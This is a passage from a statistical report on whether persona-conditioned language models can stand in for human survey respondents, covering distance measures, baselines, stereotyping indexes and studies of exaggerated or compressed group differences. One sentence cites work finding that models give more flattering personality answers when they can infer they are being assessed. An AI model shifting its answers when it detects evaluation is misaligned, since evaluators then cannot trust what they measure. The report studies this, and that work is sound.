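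Jensen-Shannon divergence is much higher for the last two models because they never answer "disagree", which a fifth of the people choose. Wasserstein distance is lowest for the 50/50/0 model because it shifts that fifth of the answers only one step, from "disagree" to "neutral".

Santurkar's team chose Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the answer options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the group, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3 steps. However, Wasserstein distance treats all steps as equal, and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a list of religions.

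Distance measures don't show the direction of an error. The first two models in the table score almost the same on all three measures, yet agreement is 70% for one and 30% for the other, so a pollster also needs to see the percentages.

### What the early comparisons found

Santurkar and colleagues calculated an alignment score by dividing the Wasserstein distance by its maximum, subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over all questions. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since replaced. For comparison, they also scored groups of people against each other. Without a persona, every model was further from the US public than any of the 60 groups was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

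They then tested personas for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They introduced each persona in three ways and, for every question, counted only the version that came closest to the human answers. This favours the models, because a pollster asking a new question would have no human answers to guide that choice. Most models still improved only modestly, and the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained.

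In 2023, a team of political scientists ran a more detailed test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. They used "feeling thermometers", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They gave the model personas that matched the age, race, income, party and other details of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 ANES, and had it answer 30 times for each participant.

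Each of the model's overall averages was within one standard deviation of the human average, though this is a lenient test because people's ratings vary so much. The model's ratings varied too little. Someone using the synthetic data to plan a survey would have concluded that 33 participants were enough to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012, but based on the human data, they would have needed nearly ten times as many.

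The team also used regression to estimate how each personal characteristic relates to the ratings when the others are held constant, which is what political scientists usually want from such data. Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the wrong sign. The match with human ratings also depended heavily on telling the model each person's politics. When the researchers removed party, ideology and other political details from the personas, the errors grew sharply for ratings of politically charged groups, such as Muslims and gay people.

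### Population, group and individual

The thermometer results show why "the model matches the survey" is too vague. A model can match the population's overall answers while misrepresenting every group in it, as with the 55/45 question. Predicting individuals' answers is a separate task, and doing it well can conflict with matching the group's answers.

In the group that splits 50/30/20, a model that answers "agree" for every member is right about 50% of them. A model that draws its answers at random in those same proportions is right about 38% on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). The first model therefore scores higher on individual accuracy, even though it attributes one opinion to every member, which is a stereotype by the definition used here.

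The Brier score avoids this problem by scoring the model's probabilities. For each person, it adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the person's answer, counting the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better. For this group, the correct 50/30/20 split averages 0.62, 70/20/10 averages 0.68, and putting 100% on the most common answer averages 1.00. The correct split doesn't score 0 because members of the group disagree and the model can't predict which member will give which answer.

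In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models eight of a person's earlier survey answers, with or without that person's demographic record. They measured error with the Brier score for individuals and total variation for groups and the whole sample. Adding the record improved the median model's Brier score by only 3% in a Pew survey and 1% in an international one. The models' estimates for the whole sample were off by 22 to 51 percentage points without the record, and adding it reduced the error by less than one point. A simple regression fitted to other respondents' answers was off by about two points.

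The demographic record helped little in matching individuals' answers or the overall total, but it helped more with differences between groups. In the Pew survey, it raised the share of real group differences that the median model reproduced from 23% to 42%.

People also change their answers when asked the same question again, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that simulated 1,052 Americans and scored each simulation relative to how consistently the real person repeated their own answers. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a simulation that matches their answers 80% of the time is as accurate as the person's own repeated answers.

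Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether a demographic persona helps a model match individuals' answers, in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They took US participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and gave two models 31 of its questions. One version of the prompt described the participant by up to eight attributes, including age, income, religion and occupation. The other omitted the description but was otherwise identical. The test covered more than 70,000 participant-question pairs.

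| | Exact matches | Score with partial credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama 2 13B, no persona | 37.0% | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 13B, persona | 36.6% | 0.612 |
| Qwen3 4B, no persona | 39.1% | 0.627 |
| Qwen3 4B, persona | 39.8% | 0.627 |

None of the overall differences between persona and no persona was statistically significant. Results for most questions hardly changed, while a few changed a lot, and the largest shifts tended to be in very small groups. For example, Qwen's exact matches rose from 33.6% to 39.5% for farm owners, but there were only four farm owners. Both models are small and Llama 2 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because always giving the most common answer to each question would beat it without using any information about the participants.

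### Why a distance needs a baseline

A persona-conditioned model should at least beat a baseline, which is a simple predictor that doesn't use a language model. On the 55/45 question, a model that answers 50/50 for both groups has a total variation distance of only 0.05 from each, while the exaggerating model, which answers 90/10 and 10/90, has a distance of 0.35. A model that ignores the persona completely can get the lower distance because the groups barely differ.

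A low distance can also reflect how divided a group is. In the 39 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, answers tended towards equal shares for every option after adjustment for the options' order and labels. A model that gives equal shares is closest to whichever group is most evenly split. With three options, its distance is 0.17 from a group split 50/30/20 and 0.47 from one split 80/15/5. This difference is not evidence that the model represents the first group's views better. The researchers could predict which groups a model seemed to favour from how evenly the groups' answers were spread, regardless of how developers had trained the model.

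The most informative baseline is probably the survey average, which gives every group the same answer. It contains no information about how groups differ, so if a model scores lower, the comparison gives no evidence that the model adds any. Da Silva and colleagues made this comparison on four World Values Survey questions in five countries, using 164 combinations of model version, question and way of reading the answer. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (released in 2026), had a median accuracy of 0.83, measured as 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance. The survey average scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 cases. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models did no better than simple baselines on ordered questions.

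*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) extends the comparison to many more topics. It covers three leading models and ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, with questions on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The personas describe groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Here too, the models' group-specific answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey average. Ratto also worked on *Population Fidelity*, so the two studies are not fully independent, but they use different surveys.

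This baseline arguably has an unfair advantage, because it uses human answers to the same question the model is tested on, and companies buy synthetic respondents because they don't have those answers. A model can therefore do worse than the survey average and still be better than nothing. But doing worse still counts against the claim that the model represents particular groups. The result doesn't prove that personas made the answers worse, because the same models might have been even further off without them.

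### Which groups and which topics

Across all questions, Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a government or charity most wants to hear from. The models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely showed correctly which groups differ most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a company can't assume that an error found in one model will take the same form in another.

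On some questions, the models' answers missed group differences in access to services and other lived experiences, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. A health agency relying on such answers might conclude that every group finds it equally easy to get care.

Other studies' findings differ on whether models more often exaggerate or understate differences between groups. In Pew's test, reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), models mostly exaggerated them. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models mostly understated them, but the result depended on the kind of question. In the Pew survey they used, the median model reproduced 76% of real group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes.

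This seems to clash with Ratto's finding about lived experience, probably because some circumstances are much easier to guess from a label than others. Income nearly determines whether someone can own shares, but it is a weaker guide to whether they can get a doctor's appointment. Wang, Shan and Ku used a survey about economic inequality, so its questions on circumstances suited the income label particularly well.

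### A model that beat the survey average

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, report a better result for a current model. They convert error into a number of survey participants. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is 1 minus the sum of the squared true shares. If a model's average squared error is G, it is as accurate as

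r = V/G

random people. For the group at 50/30/20, V is 0.62. The squared error of 70/20/10 is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, so a model that made errors of this size across a whole set of questions would be worth about ten people.

On 961 older survey questions about whole populations, the sixteen models' estimates were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 23 people. Giving every option an equal share was as accurate as surveying 4 people. Using another population's answer to the same question was as accurate as surveying 10, which was better than any of the five open models. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was still unreliable on individual questions, and the worst tenth of them accounted for half of its total squared error.

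For groups, the researchers used 246 questions from weekly US polls in October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. The strongest model was as informative as answers from 27 members of the group, which beat the overall poll result, equivalent to only 15. When the prompt also included the overall result, the model was as informative as answers from 163 members.

Bang's result may be consistent with Ratto's. Bang's groups included supporters of each party and voters for each 2024 candidate. These groups disagree so strongly on many questions that the average suits neither side. Ratto's groups were all social and demographic, and the average is harder to beat when groups are more alike. Bang's team also asked the model for a group's percentages directly, instead of having it answer as a member. The figure of 27 is for their best model only.

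A sample of 27 people is also small. On a question that splits 60/40, its result is typically wrong by about nine percentage points, which is too much error to detect most group differences. The figure of 163 is more useful, but a pollster has to run a real survey to get the overall result.

### Errors in the human answers

All these comparisons treat the survey answers as the group's true views, but they often aren't, most obviously when the group's sample is small. The World Values Survey test by Taday Morocho's team had 27 Buddhists. On a 60/40 question, their answers would typically be about nine points away from those of US Buddhists as a whole, so even a model that matched US Buddhists perfectly would show an average total variation of about 0.075. Minorities usually have smaller samples, so any model will tend to look worse on them. Bang's team corrected for this in their group comparisons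 by subtracting the expected sampling error from the measured error. Taday Morocho's team also didn't use the survey's weights, so their sample may not reflect the US population.

The wording of a question can change people's answers, so a survey measures the response to one particular wording. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which models reacted to wording changes that had no effect on people. Persona answers may therefore match survey answers on one version of a question but not on another that people would treat as the same.

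Some people also give survey answers they think are respectable, which is known as social desirability bias. Santurkar and colleagues note that the Pew panel behind OpinionQA has had this problem. If people are franker in anonymous online posts than with pollsters, a model trained on those posts could be closer than the survey to what a group privately thinks, and get a worse score as a result. But *Probable but Not Valid* cites other work in which models gave more flattering answers to personality questions when they could infer that someone was assessing them. A model and a survey can therefore agree because both lean towards the respectable answer.

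Opinions also change after a survey ends. Wang, Shan and Ku compared a Pew survey from 2019 with models that included GPT-6.1 Terra, from 2026, so part of the mismatch may be real change in what Americans think. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between successive rounds of a German election survey, and suggested that a recently trained model might help to estimate opinion when the last survey is old. Over short periods, though, an earlier survey is usually a much better guide than a model. When the US polls in Bang's study repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as accurate as a survey of 286 people, while the models on their own were only as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people.

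Conversely, a model may have seen the survey results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited US study, but between 13 and 79 on the six other survey programmes. Bang's team suspected memorisation, so they also tested the models on 250 poll questions from after the end of training. The models ranked in nearly the same order, with values from 7 to 49. A high score on an old, famous survey is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict answers to new questions.

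*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that people may republish model-generated answers as though they were survey data. If those answers end up in future reference data, a model could score well by matching the mistakes of earlier models.

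## Measuring whether differences between groups are exaggerated or compressed

For two groups and a yes/no question, researchers can check for exaggeration or compression by comparing the percentage-point gap between the groups in the model's answers with the gap in people's answers. Seven political categories or 63 countries give many such gaps, so it helps to summarise them in one statistic.

### Eta-squared and the stereotyping index

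Eta-squared (η²) is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each person's answer and the overall average. The variation between groups is the same sum, but with each person's answer replaced by their group's average. Dividing the variation between groups by the total gives 0 if all the groups have the same average, and 1 if knowing someone's group is enough to know their answer.

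On the 55/45 question, if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and the groups are the same size, the overall average is 0.5. Every answer is 0.5 away from that average, or 0.25 when squared. Each group's average is 0.05 away, or 0.0025 when squared. So η² is 0.0025/0.25, or 0.01, which means group membership explains 1% of the variation.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng define the stereotyping index as

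index = η² in the model − η² among people

A positive index means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

Eta-squared only works for answers that make sense as numbers. "Strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" can be 1 to 4, but a list of religions has no such order. Chen's team therefore added a companion index based on Cramér's V, which needs no numbers. It compares the count for each combination of group and answer with the count expected if the groups didn't differ:

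χ² = Σ (count − expected)² / expected

V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))]

Here n is the number of answers and k is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of options. With 100 people in each group, the 55/45 question has four counts, each 5 away from an expected 50. That makes χ² = 4 × 25/50 = 2, and V = √(2/200) = 0.10. The companion index is again the model's V minus people's V.

| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | η² | Index | Companion index |
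|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | 0.01 | | |
| Model that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | 0.64 | +0.63 | +0.70 |
| Model that compresses | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Model that reverses | 45% | 55% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The model that reverses the groups gets a perfect score on both indexes, because neither takes account of which group is higher.

The index is also asymmetric. It can't fall below minus the human η², which is −0.01 here, but it can rise to +0.99. If a model exaggerates the difference on one such question as much as in the table and erases it on another, its average index is +0.31. So when groups hardly differ, a positive average is weak evidence that the model exaggerates on most questions.

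### The largest test of the index

Chen's team applied the index to two surveys. They took 10 questions from the 2016–2024 rounds of the General Social Survey (GSS), on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. They took another 16 from the World Values Survey, asked in 63 countries, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and religion. They drew about 100 real participants for each question and gave their demographic profiles to four models. The US profiles included political views and party.

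One prompt asked the model to predict the person's answer, and another asked for the probability of each option. For comparison, the researchers built a lookup table from survey participants they had set aside. For a US profile, the table gives the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it matches on degree and race alone, and if that still leaves too few, it uses everyone.

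| | GSS, correct answers | GSS, index (one answer / probabilities) | World Values Survey, correct answers | World Values Survey, index (one answer / probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | | 38.8% | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | +0.048 / +0.059 | 17.0% | +0.087 / +0.056* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | +0.081 / +0.104 | 23.6% | +0.107 / +0.103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | +0.026 / +0.026* | 17.9% | +0.030 / unusable |
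| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | +0.051 / +0.031 | 24.9% | +0.136 / +0.054 |

Each index figure is the median across pairs of a question and a grouping, such as happiness by race. The figures for correct answers are from the one-answer prompt. An asterisk marks results where the model often failed to return valid probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B failed 85% of the time on the World Values Survey.

No model beat the lookup table on either survey, with either prompt. A logistic regression on the same demographic details beat the table on the GSS, scoring 62.2%. The models also did worse than the table on measures that give partial credit, so near misses alone don't explain the result.

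Yet with the probability prompt, the models' overall answers to the US questions were very close to the public's, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.011 and 0.023.

The differences between political groups were often far too large in the models' answers. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to about 67% for the model. The share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13 to 24% across seven political categories.

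The rise in η² from 1.5% to 67% means that the differences between groups grew about twelvefold relative to the differences within them, measured in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of spread. That is a very large exaggeration, but it is smaller than the 45-fold ratio of the two percentages because η² is built from squares.

The researchers also considered how a marketing team might use such answers. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest segments (groups of customers or voters) on each question. With the one-answer prompt, Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The highest segment in Sonnet's answers differed from the highest in the human data in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the international ones.

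Some of the splits barely existed among people. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74. Chen's team called a split spurious if the gap was at most 10 points among people and at least 25 in the model. By that rule, 28% of Sonnet's international cases were spurious, as were up to 41% of those for Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

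### Small samples inflate the index

I'd treat the extreme examples as much stronger evidence than these medians and rates. Chen's team calculated the human figures from the full surveys, with thousands of people, but the models' figures from about 100 personas per question. In a small sample, group averages differ by chance, so η² comes out too high. If there are k groups, n people and no real differences at all, its expected value is

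(k − 1) / (n − 1)

For seven political categories and 100 personas, that is 6/99, or 0.06. Most of the median indexes in the table are between 0.03 and 0.11, so chance could account for much of them. Running each persona twice hardly helps, because the two Claude models gave different answers on the two runs only 1 to 3% of the time on the GSS.

Cramér's V has the same problem, because chance alone gives a V of about 0.24 with seven groups, two options and 100 personas, and about 0.10 with two groups. The median companion index on the GSS was 0.108 for Haiku and 0.152 for Sonnet. The paper's checks for multiple testing, repeated participants and survey weights don't address this problem.

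The gap between the highest and lowest segments is even more sensitive to chance. Suppose there are five segments of 20 personas, and every persona has a 30% chance of picking the high end of the scale. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 24 points. The threshold for a spurious split was 25 points, so a model with no group differences could often cross it. In a poll of 100 real people, the wrong segment would also often come out highest.

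Gaps due to chance would be smaller if the model's answers varied little, so it's hard to say how far the published rates would fall. The personas came from real survey participants, so researchers can easily fix this by calculating the human η² and gaps from those same 100 people's survey answers.

The difference between 1.5% and 67% in the bank result is too large to come from sampling error. The 74-point education gap also remains large, with a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points. But for US attitudes, the η² index is a limited basis for a general estimate because it uses only three questions (happiness, gender roles and banks). The answers to the other questions have no numerical order.

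The table is also weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that more capable models stereotype more. The smallest model has the lowest index on both surveys, but it is also one of the least accurate, and random errors add variation within each group, which lowers η². A model that ignored the persona and answered at random would have an index at or slightly below zero, apart from chance variation.

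### Flattening without exaggeration

Even in a large sample, η² can rise while the differences between groups stay exactly right. Suppose two equal groups rate something on a slider from 1 to 5. Their averages are 3.2 and 2.8, and the SD within each group is 1. Each average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3, so the variation between groups is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variation within them is 1² = 1:

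η² = 0.04 / (0.04 + 1) ≈ 0.04

Now take a model with the same averages but an SD of only 0.3:

η² = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.31

The index is +0.27, although the model has both averages right. Its only error is flattening, which means too little variety within each group.

For two groups of equal size, η² depends only on the gap between their means divided by the SD. If a model shrinks the gap and the SD by the same proportion, the index stays at zero.

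| | Group averages | SD within groups | η² | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 and 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | |
| Right gap, too little variety | 3.2 and 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.31 | +0.27 |
| Small gap, too little variety | 3.06 and 2.94 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 |

The last model has lost 70% of the difference between the groups and 70% of the variety within them, but its index is perfect.

This matters because flattening is common. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee found it in GPT-3.5 Turbo's feeling-thermometer ratings. Chen's team use "flattening" to mean washing out the differences between groups, and they present their own result as the opposite. In the sense used here, flattening can occur alongside the exaggerated differences they report, and either error can raise the index.

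The model's averages on the bank question must also have moved apart, because flattening alone can't explain the result. When people have to choose whole numbers, a group with an average of 3.2 must include some people at 3 or below and some at 4 or above. Its SD is therefore at least 0.4, which limits η² to 0.20 in the slider example. On the bank question, the real averages are so close together that the limit is far below 67%.

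### Always giving the most common answer

The group averages can move if the model always gives each group's most common answer. For example, if two equal-sized groups split 55/45 and 45/55 on a question, their answers become 100/0 and 0/100, and η² rises from 0.01 to 1.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* uses a one-answer prompt about how "this specific person" would answer, which encourages the model to give the group's most common answer. That answer is the best guess for any one person, but it represents the group poorly.

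The same tendency can also erase a difference. If 65% of one group and 55% of the other say yes, the model answers yes for everyone and the gap disappears. With no variation in the answers, η² is 0/0, which is undefined. This may be why, with the one-answer prompt, Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B have an index for only 8 combinations of US question and grouping, while Sonnet has one for 12. The paper gives no reason, but if this is the explanation, the median leaves out the questions on which these models compressed the differences most.

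Asking for probabilities cut Llama 3.3 70B's index from 0.136 to 0.054 on the World Values Survey, but raised Sonnet's from 0.081 to 0.104 on the GSS. This method should solve the problem if the model's probabilities are accurate, so picking the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation, at least for Sonnet.

A model can also be overconfident without going all the way to 100%. The effect on the gap then depends on where the groups start. Here is a model that has the right order but triples the log odds of every answer:

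| People, A and B | Gap | Model, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 65% and 35% | 29 points |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 93% and 77% | 16 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 99.9% and 98.5% | 1 point |

It exaggerates the difference between groups on a question that divides people evenly and nearly erases it on one where most people agree. Dividing the log odds by three, as temperature calibration would, corrects all three rows.

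I think this explains a lot of the apparent conflict in the literature. It would also explain two results from Pew Research Center's September 2026 test of digital twins, a common name for synthetic respondents modelled on individual people. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, but they also made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, chapter on how well the twins replicated public opinion). Smith also reports that they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

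Overconfidence is one possible cause of both findings, even though groups can't differ much on an answer that nearly everyone gives. An overconfident model would produce the two findings on different questions. It could also produce both on the same question if an answer is nearly universal within one group and rare in another.

### Exaggerated differences and invented ones

Suppose two groups of people answer four questions, and two models answer for them. Each figure is group A's "yes" percentage minus group B's.

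| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Model X | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Model Y | 0 | −5 | 20 | 10 | 8.75 |

Model X doubles every real difference between groups, so someone who knew this could recover the real differences by halving the model's. This pattern fits the kernel-of-truth account of stereotypes, in which people start from a real difference and exaggerate it.

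Model Y misses the largest real difference, reverses two others and creates a 20-point gap where people don't differ. Halving its gaps would change the size of some of these errors but wouldn't remove them. Yet model Y looks slightly better than model X when judged by the average size of the gaps.

The correlation between the people's gaps and the model's distinguishes the two models, at 1 for model X and −0.64 for model Y. But it would also be 1 for a model with gaps of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are only a tenth the size of the people's. To measure size as well, researchers need the slope of a line that predicts the model's gaps from the people's. The slope is 2 for model X, 0.1 for the model with tiny gaps and −1.1 for model Y.

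With more than two groups, a model can also get the order of the groups wrong on a single question. Its answers might correctly show a wide spread between age groups but put the oldest group at the wrong end. Such errors were common in the tests by Ratto and by Zhou's team.

For someone using the answers, the order of the groups usually matters more than the size of the gap between them. A charity deciding which of two groups to help first can still choose correctly if the model doubles the gap, but not if it reverses the order.

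### Differences between countries

*Cultural Divergence Preservation*, from September 2026, proposes a measure for comparing many countries at once. For each question, the researchers average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and that average, and take the mean over all countries and questions. Finally they divide the result for the model by the result for people:

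CDP = divergence in the model / divergence among people

A score of 100% means the countries differ as much in the model as in reality. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls scores below 100% "flattening" and scores above it "caricature". These correspond to compression and exaggeration in this report, because both concern the differences between groups.

The percentages exaggerate changes in the gaps between groups, because Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Doubling every gap gives a score of about 400%, and halving every gap gives about 25%. In the paper's experiment on altered human data, making each country's deviation from the average 1.5 times as large raised the score to between 231 and 254%, close to 1.5² = 225%. Shrinking the deviations by a fifth on the World Values Survey lowered it to 62%, close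 to 0.8² = 64%.

The study tested four open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 2 families, with 300 synthetic respondents for each country and method. It used six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a 50-question personality test for three countries.

| What the persona contained | CDP across models and surveys | Rough size of gaps compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
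| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| A short persona expanded into a profile, plus country | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| A detailed profile of traits, beliefs and lifestyle, plus country | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The last column is only an approximation because it is the square root of the score, but the pattern is clear. The same models exaggerated differences between countries when the prompt gave only the country, and compressed them when it also included a detailed profile. Similarly, Zhou's team found that in base models a trait had much less effect inside a full profile than on its own.

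The detailed profiles also came closest to people's answers by the usual measures, with the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey. A researcher choosing a method by distance alone would usually have picked them, even though they compressed differences between countries the most in all eight.

Distance is a poor guide here because the models' other errors are so large that removing every difference between countries would barely change the distance. In the experiment on altered human data, Chae and colleagues made every country's answers identical. This added an error only 9.3% as large as the real models' median error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% as large on the personality test.

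Two features of the prompts make the explanation less certain. First, the detailed profiles drew their traits from the same fixed list for every country, so Kenyans and Germans got the same mix of personalities and beliefs. Some of the compression may come from that choice rather than from the models. Second, the country-only prompt described all 300 respondents from a country identically, so their answers could differ only through the model's random choice of tokens. If those answers were too uniform, the score would rise for the same reason that flattening raises η².

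The score also doesn't measure whether the countries are in the right order. If the model swapped Germany's and India's answers, the score would still be 100%. Chae's team acknowledge this and suggest adding a check on the order.

### Why studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because models do exaggerate differences between groups on some topics and compress them on others, as Ratto found. One likely reason is where the groups fall on the scale. Another may be the training data, which contains a great deal about what liberals and conservatives think of gender roles but probably much less about how renters and homeowners differ in their trust of scientists.

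The choice of groups matters for a similar reason. Chen's team found their most striking results for political views, where the label describes a person's opinions, whereas sex or region indicates much less about what someone thinks of banks. A study that includes political labels in its average may therefore find more exaggeration than one that uses only social and demographic groups.

The studies' prompts differ even more. Wang, Shan and Ku, who mostly found compression, gave their models eight of each person's earlier survey answers, while Chen's team gave only a demographic profile. With eight earlier answers in the prompt, a model can rely less on race or income to predict the next one, so one would expect smaller differences between groups. The results of *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, which used the same models and questions throughout, suggest the same effect.

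The choice of questions can determine whether researchers find exaggeration or compression. If they include only questions on which groups differ a lot, the model has plenty of room to compress the differences. On a question where groups don't differ at all, the model can only match them or exaggerate. On question 1, for example, Model Y reduces a real gap of 10 points to zero, and on question 3 it produces a gap of 20 points where there is no real gap. A researcher who used only question 1 would report compression, and one who used only question 3 would report exaggeration.

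The measures themselves introduce bias. The stereotyping index can rise much further than it can fall, and it rises when answers within a group are too uniform. The gap between the highest and lowest groups grows with the number of groups, especially in small samples. A slope captures only differences that line up with real ones, so a model with large differences that don't match the real ones can have a slope near zero and appear to compress differences.

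A study can avoid most of these problems by publishing the gap on every question in percentage points, for both people and the model, with equally large samples of each. It should also publish the SD within each group, since η² combines this with the gap. Readers can then work out the size and order of the differences. For the bank question, the study would list the model's seven percentages next to the real ones, which range from 13% to 24%.

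## Finding which parts of a persona the model relies on

A persona usually combines several facts, so a distorted answer doesn't show which fact caused the distortion. If a model's answers for Black Republicans are inaccurate, the model may be giving party too much weight, race too little, or both. Researchers can investigate this by looking at people whose attributes predict different answers, because a model that applies a stereotype should do worst on people who don't fit it.

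### People who don't fit

Suppose party and race both affect support for a policy, and a model exaggerates the effect of party and ignores race.

| | People, in favour | Model, in favour | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| White Republicans | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Black Democrats | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Black Republicans | 60% | 85% | +25 points |

Among people, being Republican adds 40 points of support and being Black subtracts 10. In the model, being Republican adds 70 and being Black changes nothing. Both mistakes raise the figure for Black Republicans, so the model's error is largest for that group. For Black Democrats the mistakes partly cancel, so the error is smaller than for White Democrats even though the model ignores race. A small error for a minority group is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that group accurately.

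The overall total can hide all of this, as it did on the 55/45 question.

The test has to use groups rather than individuals, because even an accurate description of a group doesn't show which members disagree with the majority. Researchers therefore need enough members of an unusual group to learn what the group thinks, but any survey includes few people from such groups.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) studied a related case, which they called incongruous personas: those that combine traits that rarely go together in survey data, such as being a liberal and supporting higher military spending. They found that models were harder to steer towards these personas and sometimes gave the view typical of the demographic group instead of the one in the prompt. Ignoring the stated view is a more serious failure than guessing wrongly about Black Republicans, because the prompt already gives the person's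 opinion.

### Comparing the weights

For the policy above, a regression on party and race has the equation

support = a + b × Republican + c × Black

where each attribute is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher fits the equation once to people's answers and once to the model's answers for the same people. Here, b is 0.40 for people and 0.70 for the model, while c is −0.10 for people and 0 for the model.

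Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) made this comparison in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, using 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with more than 17,000 participants that year. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and the number of models differs between its abstract (18) and its results (30). They rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so the weight for age, for example, covers the full range from youngest to oldest, and readers can compare it with the weight for party.

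The researchers used ordinary linear regression for the full set of questions. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes/no answers, has no finite best-fitting weight for party if every Republican persona gives one answer and every Democratic persona gives the other. They also left out questions on which more than 90% of a model's answers were the same. On all the issues they analysed, the models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

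Knowing a person's party helps predict their answers to these questions. Always giving the majority answer would be right about 57% of the time, while the best model, Claude 3 Haiku, was right 72% of the time and the worst was right 60.5% of the time. So a model can use an attribute to beat a simple baseline and still exaggerate that attribute's effect.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured the exaggeration. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini personas based on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the answers on 15 attitude questions. The personas included personal values as well as demographic details.

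| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona explains, as a share of people's total variation | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variation the persona explains, as a share of the source's own total | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with the average answer expected for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the real person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

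The values in the second row, like the stereotyping index, rise when a model's answers vary too little within groups. Measuring against people's total variation avoids this problem, and the persona still explains 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation as it does among people.

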